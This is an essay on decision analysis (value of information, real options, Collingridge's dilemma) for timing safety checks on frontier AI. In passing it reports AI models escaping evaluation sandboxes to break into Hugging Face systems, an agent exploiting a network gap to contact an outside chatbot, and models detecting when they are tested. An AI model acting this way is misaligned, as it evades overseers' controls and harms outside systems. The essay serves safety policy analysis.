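# Value of information and real options in timing safety checks on frontier AI

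## Deciding at which stage to check a frontier AI system

Value of information and real options are two tools of decision analysis, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding, compared with deciding now. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to take a costly step later, when the decision-maker knows more. Both tools apply to the question of when in a new AI system's life its developer or a regulator should check it for dangers. An early check has little evidence to go on, while a late one has more, but by then the system may already have done harm or outsiders may have copies of it.

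Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, at present the strongest models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A developer trains a frontier model by running a very large computation that sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The company's staff then start to use the model, and later the public does. A check is a test or review whose result can stop, delay or change the next of these steps, so a test that nobody would act on does not count.

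### What each stage offers

A developer can check a system at four stages: before training, after training but before staff use it, before public release, and after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) makes a similar division into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next, according to a Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

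Before training, there is no model to test. Of the sources that OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists for a risk assessment, only outside research, expert opinion and experience with other models are available this early. But the developer can still change almost everything. It has not yet spent the computing power, there is nothing to steal, and stopping would mean a delay. For example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August of that year the company held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it trained and tested at smaller scale to gather evidence about how the model would behave.

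Training also lasts long enough for developers to check a system partway through. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new regulatory institutions, suggests running evaluations during training as well as after it, to find threats sooner. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. For questions of timing, a check in the middle of a run works like a check before training, because it comes before the rest of the run.

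After training and before staff use, testers can examine the model itself for the first time, in a sandbox, a computing environment with restricted access to files and networks. The developer can still retrain the model, add safeguards or shelve it. Control over the model is high but incomplete, because testing it requires running it. 日本時事新聞 reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company.

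Letting staff use a system is a large step, separate from testing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that build them, where staff may use them to automate AI research. At OpenAI, a model in staff use can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the company regards this as a big change in risk. Laws may not cover staff use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that if a legal duty begins only when a company places a product on the market, it is unclear whether the duty covers a system that only employees use.

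By the time of the check before public release, the developer has a record of real work, which can reveal unexpected behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for long periods, that behaved in unwanted ways during limited staff use, which the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures and strengthened the safeguards before letting staff back in. A regulator can also step in at this stage. Under the "release gate" in the 2025 proposal for new institutions, an authority that found the evidence of safety too weak could demand more tests, more safeguards or further training before authorising a release.

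The best evidence comes after release, because it reflects the full range of users, including those who are trying to misuse the system. OpenAI looks for such users across many accounts at once, which no laboratory test can imitate. If the evidence is bad, a company that runs the model on its own computers can still restrict it or switch it off, but a company that has published the weights can do neither.

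### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the tension between evidence and control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). It is known as Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is young, a society can still steer it but knows too little about the harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

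Control over a technology shrinks for social reasons as much as technical ones. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that people and firms arrange their habits and investments around a technology as it spreads, and then have an interest in keeping it as it is. For example, millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts too early may entrench ineffective measures, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the history of the internet, warning that the opportunity to set effective rules may not last.

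Some technologies have been controlled successfully, so the dilemma is wrong if taken literally to mean that it is always too early or too late to act. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts civil aviation and, more contentiously, civilian nuclear power among the successes. Both carry a small, hard-to-calculate chance of a terrible accident, but a limited number of competent organisations run the facilities, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. In other fields, regulators usually started late and caught up, which was good enough as long as natural systems did not collapse suddenly or suffer irreversible damage.

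Frontier AI does not fit this history neatly. The same article lists diffuse and weakly defined capabilities among the features that make risks hard to manage, and a general-purpose system has such capabilities almost by definition. But only a few companies train frontier models, so in that respect the field looks more like aviation, at least until one of them publishes its model's weights. The dilemma is therefore probably more severe for AI than for car exhaust, but how much more severe depends on the system and the stage.

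In Collingridge's dilemma, knowledge of a technology increases with time while control over it decreases. The best moment to act depends on how quickly each changes, which the dilemma does not specify. Collingridge proposed rules for deciding under ignorance, such as keeping options open. An analyst who is willing to estimate probabilities can go further and compare the stages numerically, which is more manageable for one model over some months than for a whole technology over decades.

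### The terms of the calculation

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. A bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 4 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3.

The prior is the probability of danger that the analyst assigns before running the check. An analyst who thinks 50 of every 1,000 models like this one are dangerous has a prior of 5 percent.

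Two rates describe the quality of a check. Its sensitivity is the probability that it flags a dangerous system. A test that flags 40 of those 50 dangerous models has a sensitivity of 80 percent. Its false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags a safe system. If the test also flags 95 of the 950 safe models, that rate is 10 percent. An analyst needs both rates, because a test that flags every model has perfect sensitivity but is useless. Improving one rate often worsens the other. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor for long-running models deliberately cautious, and has since been trying to reduce needless interruptions without weakening the protection.

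Both rates are hard to estimate for frontier models, since nobody has 50 models known to be dangerous on which to try out a test. Sensitivity is also a concern because Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before deployment.

A commitment is a step that is difficult or impossible to undo. Publishing a model's weights is a clear example, since anyone can copy the files and the developer cannot recall the copies.

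Remaining control is the share of the possible loss that an order to stop can still prevent at a given stage. If the possible loss is 100, and 30 of that has already happened or become unavoidable when the order comes, remaining control is 70 percent. It depends on the speed of the response as well as the stage. 日本時事新聞 reports that in September 2026 an agent in training at OpenAI found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a central system that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This helps greatly against harm that builds up over hours, but it cannot recall a message that has already been sent.

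With these terms the dilemma becomes a sum. Suppose an early check would catch half of all dangerous systems, at a stage when all of the loss is still preventable. It prevents 0.5 × 1 = 50 percent of the expected loss. A later check would catch 90 percent of dangerous systems, but remaining control has fallen to 40 percent, so it prevents only 0.9 × 0.4 = 36 percent. The early check wins even though it is a much worse test. If remaining control at the later stage were 60 percent, the late check would prevent 54 percent and the order would flip. The two are level when remaining control is about 56 percent. (This leaves out false alarms and the cost of checking, either of which could change the ranking.)

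### A running example

Suppose a developer can either go ahead with a system or stop, and the system has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. Going ahead gains 10 if the system is safe and loses 100 if it is dangerous, and stopping gives 0. The numbers are made up to illustrate the method, and the units are arbitrary.

| Choice | System is safe (95%) | System is dangerous (5%) | Expected value |
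|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead unchecked | 10 | −100 | 4.5 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value in the first row is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. With no check available, a developer who cares only about expected value goes ahead, even though the loss would be ten times the gain.

Going ahead and stopping are equally good when the probability of danger is 1 in 11, or about 9.1 percent, because the expected gain and loss then cancel out. Evidence that raised the probability from 5 percent to 10 percent would therefore reverse the decision to go ahead, even though it would fall far short of proving danger.

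The example also counts all gains and losses equally, whoever they fall on. A developer who would bear only half of the loss of 100 would value going ahead at 9.5 − 2.5 = 7, and would continue until the probability of danger reached 1 in 6. So a company and a regulator could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to stop.

### Six questions for the analyst

An analyst has to answer six questions to find out whether a check would improve on 4.5 and, if so, at which stage. The questions are in this order because an unfavorable answer to an early one can make the rest unnecessary.

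1. **What could the check change?** If the developer would go ahead whatever the result, the check adds nothing to the decision, however accurate it is.
2. **How good is it?** This means its sensitivity and its false-alarm rate at the stage in question. The same test can do better on a finished model than on a small prototype.
3. **What does it cost?** Part of the cost is delay, which postpones the benefits of a system that may well be safe. Part is computing power: in August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its monitoring took roughly 20 percent as much computing as the model activity it covered.
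4. **How much control remains?** A correct alarm is worth only as much as the loss that the developer can still prevent.
5. **How does evidence arrive?** Some of it comes with time while the technology stays at its present scale, which is learning by waiting. Some comes only from scaling the technology up or using it, which is learning by doing. The failures that OpenAI found during staff use were of this second kind, and a longer wait before staff use, with the same evaluations, would not have brought them out.
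6. **What do rivals do?** The table gives stopping a value of 0, as if the danger went away when one developer stopped. If a competitor then builds a similar system with less care, stopping is worth less than 0.

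## Calculating what a single check is worth

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out how to calculate the value of information in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard developed the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966). In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Skyrms traces the core idea to two manuscript pages Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as well established in health economics, where analysts use it to judge whether a study would be worth its cost.

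### The decision threshold

In the running example, with its gain of 10 and loss of 100, the threshold for stopping is a 9.1 percent probability of danger, or 10/110. For any gain G and loss L, if stopping gives 0, then

threshold = G / (G + L).

A larger loss lowers the threshold. If the loss were 1,000, the threshold would be just under 1 percent, and a developer with a prior of 5 percent would stop without running any test. A check is worth something only if at least one of its possible results would move the probability across the threshold.

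### Perfect and imperfect checks

Suppose first that the check never makes a mistake. In the 95 percent of cases where the system is safe, the developer goes ahead and gains 10. In the other 5 percent, the developer stops and gets 0. The expected value is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, compared with 4.5 without the check, so the expected value of perfect information is 5.0.

No real test is this good, so no test of this system can be worth more than 5.0. The developer can therefore turn down any test that costs 6 without estimating its error rates.

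The expected value of sample information is the same calculation for a check that makes mistakes. Take a check with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. (Assume here that the developer knows both rates.) Bayes' rule gives the probability of danger after a flag:

(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 29.6 percent.

After a flag, the probability of danger is 29.6 percent. Most flags are therefore false alarms, but this probability is still far above the threshold, so the developer should stop. After a clean result, the probability of danger is 0.01 / 0.865, or about 1.2 percent, and the developer should go ahead.

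With this check, the developer goes ahead with a safe system 85.5 percent of the time and with a dangerous one 1 percent of the time. The expected value is 0.855 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 7.55, which is 3.05 more than without the check. Counting only the flagged systems gives the same difference. The developer avoids a loss of 100 in 4 percent of all cases and forgoes a gain of 10 in 9.5 percent, so the check adds 0.04 × 100 − 0.095 × 10 = 3.05.

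Now take a weaker check, with a sensitivity of 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2. After a flag, the probability of danger is

(0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.015 / 0.205 ≈ 7.3 percent.

This is higher than 5 percent but still below the threshold, so the developer should go ahead anyway. A clean result lowers the probability to 0.035 / 0.795, or about 4.4 percent, so the developer should still go ahead. The check gives some information about danger, but it is worth nothing to this developer because the decision is the same either way.

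Any check in this example is worth 5 × sensitivity − 9.5 × false-alarm rate, or zero if that number is negative. A check therefore has value only if its sensitivity is more than 1.9 times its false-alarm rate. That ratio is 8 for the first check and 1.5 for the second, so only the first has value.

The last step is to subtract the cost of testing, in the same units. If the first check costs 1, its net value is 2.05. If it costs 4, the developer should skip it, even though perfect information would be worth more than 4.

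### The same check at different priors

The value of a check also depends on what the developer believed beforehand. The table varies only this prior belief and keeps the gain of 10, the loss of 100 and the first check (sensitivity 0.8, false-alarm rate 0.1).

| Prior | Best choice without a check | Value of perfect information | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Go ahead | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5% | Go ahead | 5.0 | 3.05 |
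| 9.1% | Either | 9.1 | 6.4 |
| 20% | Stop | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| 40% | Stop | 6.0 | 0 |

Information is worth most at the threshold, where the developer is least sure whether to go ahead. At a prior of 1 percent, a flag raises the probability of danger to only 7.5 percent, so even this fairly good check would not stop the developer. At a prior of 40 percent, a clean result lowers the probability only to 12.9 percent, which is still too high to go ahead. The check has value only for priors between about 1.2 and 31 percent, where its result could change the decision.

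So two people can agree about how accurate a test is and still disagree about whether to run it. Below the threshold, the test is valuable because a flag stops a system that would otherwise have gone ahead, while above it the value comes from clean results, which allow the developer to use a system that would otherwise have gone unused.

### When free information cannot hurt

None of these checks has a negative value before subtracting its cost. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this is true in general. Someone who has seen a result can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. Averaged over all possible results, ignoring them gives the same expected value as deciding now. Choosing the best action for each result gives at least as much, and more if some result makes a different action better.

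However, the proof depends on assumptions. Schwarz calls the general conclusion false in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. Skyrms accepts the theorem within standard decision theory but spells out its assumptions.

One assumption is that the test does not change what it tests. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. A test of frontier AI can go wrong more seriously by causing harm itself, as happened in July 2026 when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation.

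The calculation also assumes that the decision-maker will interpret the result correctly and act on it sensibly. Suppose a company always stops after a flag. With the weak check and a prior of 5 percent, this policy avoids an expected loss of 1.5 but gives up an expected gain of 1.9, so the company would be better off by 0.4 without the check. False reassurance can cause a much larger loss. With a prior of 20 percent, a developer who took a clean result from the weak check as permission to go ahead would have an expected value of −7.6, compared with 0 for stopping.

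Good's argument also concerns a single decision-maker. If a competitor or a regulator reacts to the result, or to the developer having it, the developer can end up worse off for having run the check. The traditional reply, as the philosopher Wheeler describes it, is that apparent exceptions involve a hidden loss from learning, which an analyst should include in the calculation. That works well for damage done by a test, which the analyst can simply subtract, but it is harder when the loss depends on how other people will respond.

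### Naming the result that would change the decision

The practical rule is to name, before running a test, the result that would change the decision. For the first check with a prior of 5 percent, that result is a flag, but no result of the weak check would change the decision. The rule is easy to apply because a rough idea of the threshold and of the test's quality is often enough to see that no result would matter.

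A company that breaks this rule reports results on which no decision depends. Testers run the evaluations and the company publishes the scores, but it would have released the model on the same day whatever the scores had been. Such results might still help someone choose safeguards or plan the next model, in which case the company should name that decision and ask which result would change it.

The rule can be too strict if the developer applies it to one check at a time. Suppose the developer runs two weak checks with independent errors, each with a sensitivity of 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2. One flag raises the probability of danger from 5 to 7.3 percent, and a second raises it to 10.6 percent, which is over the threshold. The pair is worth 0.07, although each check alone is worth nothing. This gain is very small and would disappear if both checks tended to make the same mistakes,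 but it shows that the result to name may be a combination of results from more than one check.

### Which evidence about AI would change minds?

In *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used a measure of value of information to look for the most informative questions about AI risk. They first interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction (defined as a world population below 5,000) by 2100, then suggested earlier events, each at least 10 percent likely, that would greatly change this estimate.

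The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each one, and the researchers used these and other ratings to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question on that list, and 11 experts each answered a random selection. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

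A question's score is the expected change in a person's belief from learning the answer. A dramatic event scores low if it is extremely unlikely, and so does a likely event that would barely change anyone's mind. The formula uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The researchers express the result as a percentage of the maximum, where 100 percent would mean that the answer settles the question of extinction completely. These are some of the average scores:

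| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems keep many people from voting, moving freely or using their money, by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system that has sought power, by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
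| Spending on AI is high but indicators of safety are poor, by 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned, by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The superforecasters also scored ten popular AI questions from existing forecasting websites. The highest-scoring one, about whether OpenAI would announce a solution to aligning superintelligence, scored only 0.28 percent. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

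The order within the table is much less certain. One superforecaster accounts for most of the 3.55 percent. This person gave the event a 0.5 percent chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two questions within either group. The experts' average probability of extinction also started much higher, at about 17 percent, compared with 0.25 percent for the superforecasters.

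The experts learned far more from late questions than from early ones. Questions for 2050 to 2070 had an average score of 5.9 percent, compared with 0.63 percent for 2030. The superforecasters' averages were about the same for both periods, but their top question can get a positive answer only after AI has killed a million people. The scores don't account for how much control remains when the answer arrives, so ranking by score alone could favor evidence that comes too late to use.

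Such a score also differs from the value of information in the running example. Jackson and colleagues distinguish estimation problems, where the benefit of information is a more precise estimate, from decision problems, where the benefit is a better choice. The study treats extinction risk as something to estimate. On its scale, the first check in the running example would score about 31 percent and the weak check about 0.7 percent. The weak check would score higher than all ten popular forecasting questions, yet it is worth nothing to the developer. The study's questions are a good source of ideas for what to monitor, but someone would have to attach actions, gains and losses to them to find out which are worth paying for.

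### How much testing to buy within one check

After deciding to run a check, a developer still has to decide how long to run it. Language models can respond differently to the same task each time, so testers repeat the tasks, usually a fixed number of times. This can be very expensive. According to *Optimal stopping*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, some frontier evaluations now require hundreds of millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

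The institute has released a free tool, optstop, that ends testing early when more runs would add little. Pilditch (2026) explains how it works in *Knowing When to Stop*. As results come in, the tool calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the model's true success rate with a given probability (97 percent by default). It stops testing when the interval is narrower than a width the tester has chosen, such as 5 percentage points. It can also stop when the interval is barely shrinking. The tool applies these rules to repetitions of a single task and to groups of tasks, so more testing goes where the results are still uncertain.

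Stopping early is riskiest when a model rarely succeeds, since one success at a dangerous task could be what the testers are looking for. If the estimated success rate is below 1 percent, the tool treats the interval as five times wider than it is. As a simplified example with a single task, suppose the tester starts by considering every success rate equally likely, and the model then fails 100 times in a row. The interval is then only about 4 points wide, which is narrow enough to stop, but there is still a 36 percent chance that the true rate is above 1 percent. With the safeguard, the tester would need a little over 400 straight failures to stop, and by then the chance would be about 1.5 percent.

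Pilditch tried the tool in nine settings, combining three types of scoring with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 tasks, each run ten times, for roughly 2,000 trials. The full evaluation ran to the end while the tool recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57 and 97 percent of the trials, and 81 percent on average. Savings were largest for continuous scores, at about 95 percent, and averaged 73 percent for pass-or-fail scores, because a single pass or fail carries less information. Stopping early would have changed the final score by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1.

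These are large savings for very little loss of accuracy, but they would be smaller for shorter evaluations. The nine settings also used ordinary public benchmarks, and the lowest success rate was about 5 percent, so they never triggered the safeguard for rare successes. Pilditch tested that safeguard separately. For safety checks, much of the benefit may come from how testers use the computing power they save. AISI has found that evaluations with fixed budgets can underestimate what newer models can do, and testers could use the saved computing power for longer attempts.

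The tool keeps collecting data until its estimate is precise, even after more data could no longer change the decision. Suppose a company will hold back any model that succeeds at a certain dangerous task in more than 20 percent of attempts. After 100 independent attempts, the model has succeeded 60 times. The 97 percent interval runs from about 49 to 71 percent, and narrowing it to 5 points would take about 1,800 attempts in total. But the whole interval is already well above 20 percent, so the company knows it will hold the model back, and the other 1,700 attempts would be of no use for this decision.

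Conversely, a precise estimate can still leave the company unsure which side of its limit the model is on. If the model succeeds in 19 percent of 1,200 attempts, the interval is about 5 points wide, and a tester who only wanted precision would stop. But the interval runs from 16.5 to 21.5 percent, which includes the company's limit.

Pilditch argues that precision is the natural goal when testers want to describe how well a model performs. It also makes sense when many people will use the same result for different decisions. If a check has one clear purpose, though, the stopping rule should depend on the decision it informs.

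*A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* (Dymock, Marsh and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule for deciding when a clinical trial should stop recruiting. The trial pauses at intervals for an analysis. Researchers estimate how much the next batch of data would improve the choice of treatment, subtract the cost of collecting it, and account for what happens to patients in the meantime. If the total is not positive, the trial stops recruiting. Researchers can first do the easier calculation for perfect information, and stop right away if even that would not be worth the cost.

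Under this rule, the decision to keep testing the model with a 19 percent success rate would depend on how much a mistake would matter. If the harm increases gradually with the success rate, confusing 19 percent with 21 percent matters little, and the company might reasonably stop testing while still unsure. If an attack becomes practical at 20 percent, more testing could be well worth it.

A rule that looks only one batch ahead can stop too soon, because one batch may be too small to change the decision even when several together could. Similarly, two weak checks can be useful together even when neither is worth anything alone. Dymock and colleagues give a formula for looking further ahead, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of future analyses, so they suggest looking only one or two extra steps ahead. A developer planning whole rounds of safety tests, a case the philosopher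 Nick Bostrom has modelled, also needs to consider what later rounds could add before deciding that the next one is not worth running.

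## Valuing delay when a step cannot be undone

The checks in the previous section gave their results before the developer had to decide. Better evidence often takes longer, because researchers still have to invent a test or watch how a weaker model behaves in use. In that case, the developer can go ahead, stop for good, or put off the decision.

The running example has a 5 percent chance of danger, a gain of 10 and a loss of 100. Suppose that waiting one period shrinks every later gain and loss by 20 percent, and that by the end of the wait the developer knows for certain whether the system is safe. Suppose also that going ahead cannot be undone, as with publishing the weights, so a developer who goes ahead now cannot use anything it learns afterwards.

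| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 | 4.5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, go ahead | 0.8 × 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 0.8 × 0.95 × 10 | 7.6 |

Waiting is best, even though going ahead now has a positive expected value. The developer spends no money on the information, but the delay alone lowers the expected value from 4.5 to 3.6, a loss of 0.9. The information then raises it to 7.6, a gain of 4.0, so the net gain from waiting is 3.1. The 4.0 is the 5.0 that perfect information was worth in the previous section, reduced by a fifth because it arrives late.

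This conclusion is fairly robust. Waiting is better as long as the delay preserves more than 47 percent of the value. A 22.5 percent chance of learning the truth is enough for waiting to break even, provided the developer goes ahead whenever the wait turns up nothing. But if the wait produced only the weak check's result, which would not stop this developer, waiting would be worth 3.6 and the developer should go now.

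When the only alternative was to stop, going ahead was right for any probability of danger below 9.1 percent. With the option to wait, going ahead now is best only below about 2 percent. Between those two figures, an immediate release has a positive expected value, but waiting has a higher one.

### Quasi-option value and the Dixit–Pindyck rule

Environmental economists first worked out the value of delay for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper the same year, considered irreversible developments. A planner can build on a wild valley now, or preserve it and decide again later, when more is known about its value. Conventional cost-benefit analysis replaces the valley's uncertain future value with its average. That undervalues preservation because it ignores the planner's ability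 to use what is learned later in deciding whether to build.

The quasi-option value is the part of the value of delay that comes from being able to use what is learned in the meantime. It is 4.0 in the running example. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the proof that it is never negative. The reason is much the same as in Good's theorem, and the proof does not require the planner to dislike risk.

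Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached a similar idea from finance in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a firm can build a widget factory now or wait a period to see whether the price of widgets rises or falls. The opportunity to build resembles a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up the option to build, and Dixit and Pindyck write that the "lost option value is an opportunity cost" of the investment. So even when investing now has a positive expected value, the firm should do it only if it is worth at least as much as the best plan that starts with waiting.

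Later work showed that quasi-option value differs from Dixit and Pindyck's option value, although Fisher had argued that the two are equivalent. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains that quasi-option value measures what learning is worth to someone who waits, while option value measures the net benefit of being able to wait. In the running example, quasi-option value is 4.0 and option value is 3.1, and the difference of 0.9 is the value lost by delaying.

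Confusing the two can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the prior is 1 percent instead of 5. Going ahead now is then worth 8.9, and waiting to learn the truth is worth 7.92. The quasi-option value is still positive, at 0.8, but the delay loses 1.78, so the developer should go now. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is zero here, because a developer who was free to wait would still go now. Anyone who argues for a pause because it has "option value" therefore needs to say which kind they mean and, if they mean quasi-option value, subtract the value lost to the delay.

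*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that quasi-option value also differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. If a regulator has already ordered the developer to wait, evidence that settles the question is worth 4.0. If the developer is free to choose, a guarantee that the evidence will arrive is worth only 3.1, because without it the developer would go ahead now and get 4.5. Hanemann also found that some of the results change when development can be partial, as when a company first releases a model to a few customers.

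Genetically modified crops are a useful precedent because their release may also be hard to reverse. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, Wesseler suggested in 2000 that postponing such crops in Europe has a positive quasi-option value. This alone is weak support for postponement, because quasi-option value cannot be negative and a positive figure shows only that some possible evidence would change the decision. The case for waiting also depends on what farmers and consumers lose in the meantime.

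Empirical estimates of quasi-option value are scarce. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. Something similar is probably true of frontier AI. The experts and superforecasters in *Conditional Trees* differed almost seventyfold in their average estimates of extinction risk, and a disagreement that large can easily matter more than the value of waiting one more period.

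### Releasing first and withdrawing later

Many releases are only partly irreversible. Suppose the developer runs the model on its own computers, releases it now, and learns the truth after one period anyway. If the system is dangerous, the developer withdraws it and prevents whatever share of the loss is still preventable. With remaining control *c*, the release is worth

9.5 − 5 × (1 − *c*).

Releasing now beats the 7.6 from waiting if remaining control is more than 62 percent. At 80 percent, releasing now is worth 8.5, so waiting would be a mistake. Publishing the weights leaves roughly zero control, which reduces the value of releasing now to 4.5 and makes waiting clearly better. The same evidence about a model can therefore justify offering it to customers today while holding back its weights.

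Being able to switch the model off does not by itself make remaining control high, because switching it off does not undo attacks that users have already carried out.

### Rules can be hard to undo too

Like a release, a law can be hard to undo, and then the same argument favors delaying the law.

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, working paper 1998, journal version 2000) analyses the two kinds of irreversibility together. An environmental rule imposes sunk costs, such as equipment that a power station cannot resell, which are a reason to wait before adopting it. Pollution can also do permanent damage, so adopting the rule early brings what Pindyck calls a "sunk benefit", which is a reason to hurry. Conventional cost-benefit analysis leaves out both.

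In Pindyck's numerical example, a government can eliminate emissions of 300,000 tons a year at a sunk cost of $2 billion. Each ton in the environment currently does $20 of damage a year. If that figure were certain not to change, the policy would be worthwhile at anything above $16, and adopting it now would bring a net benefit of $0.5 billion. But the damage per ton fluctuates unpredictably, with a volatility of 20 percent a year, so it might fall after the government has spent the money. The option to adopt the policy later is worth $0.78 billion, more than the benefit of adopting it now, so the government should wait until the damage reaches $32 a ton, twice the threshold without uncertainty. With a volatility of 40 percent, it should wait until about $60.

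In this model, more uncertainty always means a later rule, because adopting the policy commits society to its whole future cost, while a short delay adds only the pollution from that period. This assumption about delay is plausible for a gas that builds up over decades, and it may be plausible for AI harms that grow gradually with use. It fits poorly when the harm comes from publishing a dangerous model's weights, since adopting a rule one day late could allow the entire loss. Pindyck also acknowledges that treating all of a policy's costs as sunk may be extreme.

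A simple AI example shows how the two irreversibilities trade off. Suppose a rule costs society 2 and would prevent a loss of 100 that has a 5 percent probability. Passing the rule now is worth 5 − 2 = 3. Alternatively, legislators can wait until they know the truth and pass the rule only if the danger is real. They then pay for it only 5 percent of the time, but prevent only the share of the loss that is still preventable. Waiting is worth

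0.05 × (100*c* − 2) = 5*c* − 0.1,

which is more than 3 only if remaining control *c* is above 62 percent. (This ignores any effect of time on the value of money, and assumes that the truth really does emerge.)

This is the same figure as for releasing a model and withdrawing it later, because the two problems have the same structure. Holding back a safe system for one period reduces its value from 10 to 8, a loss of 2, which is also the loss from a needless rule. In both cases the decision-maker weighs a 95 percent chance of losing 2 needlessly against a 5 percent chance of acting too late.

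The answer depends heavily on what the rule costs:

| Cost of the rule | Value of passing it now | Waiting is better if remaining control exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 98% |
| 1 | 4 | 81% |
| 2 | 3 | 62% |
| 4 | 1 | 24% |

Delaying a rule that imposes very little burden makes sense only if almost nothing can go wrong in the meantime. With a burdensome rule, waiting can be right even if most of the loss can no longer be prevented by the time the truth is known. The decision to wait should therefore be made separately for measures as different as a duty to report test results and a ban on training, rather than for "AI regulation" as a whole.

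### Does expecting better knowledge call for caution now?

In these examples the choices are all or nothing, and the decision-maker cares only about averages. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, drop both assumptions. In their two-period model, a society consumes a good that may be toxic. The harm depends on total consumption over both periods, and research between the periods improves estimates of the toxicity. They compare two societies that start with the same beliefs, and ask whether the one that expects better research should consume less in the first period.

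Even if nothing is irreversible, better research has two opposing effects on how much people consume today. It lets society adjust its later consumption to the facts, which makes the future better on average and gives people less reason to hold back now. But society will also react more strongly to what it learns, for example by consuming heavily after good news, so its future exposure to risk varies more. Some people would prepare for that by consuming less today.

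Which effect is larger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Let *v* be the utility, or benefit, that someone gets from consumption. Absolute risk aversion, *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, measures dislike of gambles. Absolute prudence, *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how much someone saves when the future becomes riskier. The researchers found that better information calls for more caution today only if *P* is more than twice *A*. For a standard family of utility functions, in which relative risk aversion is a constant γ, *A* = γ/*c* and *P* = (γ + 1)/*c* at consumption *c*, so the condition is γ < 1.

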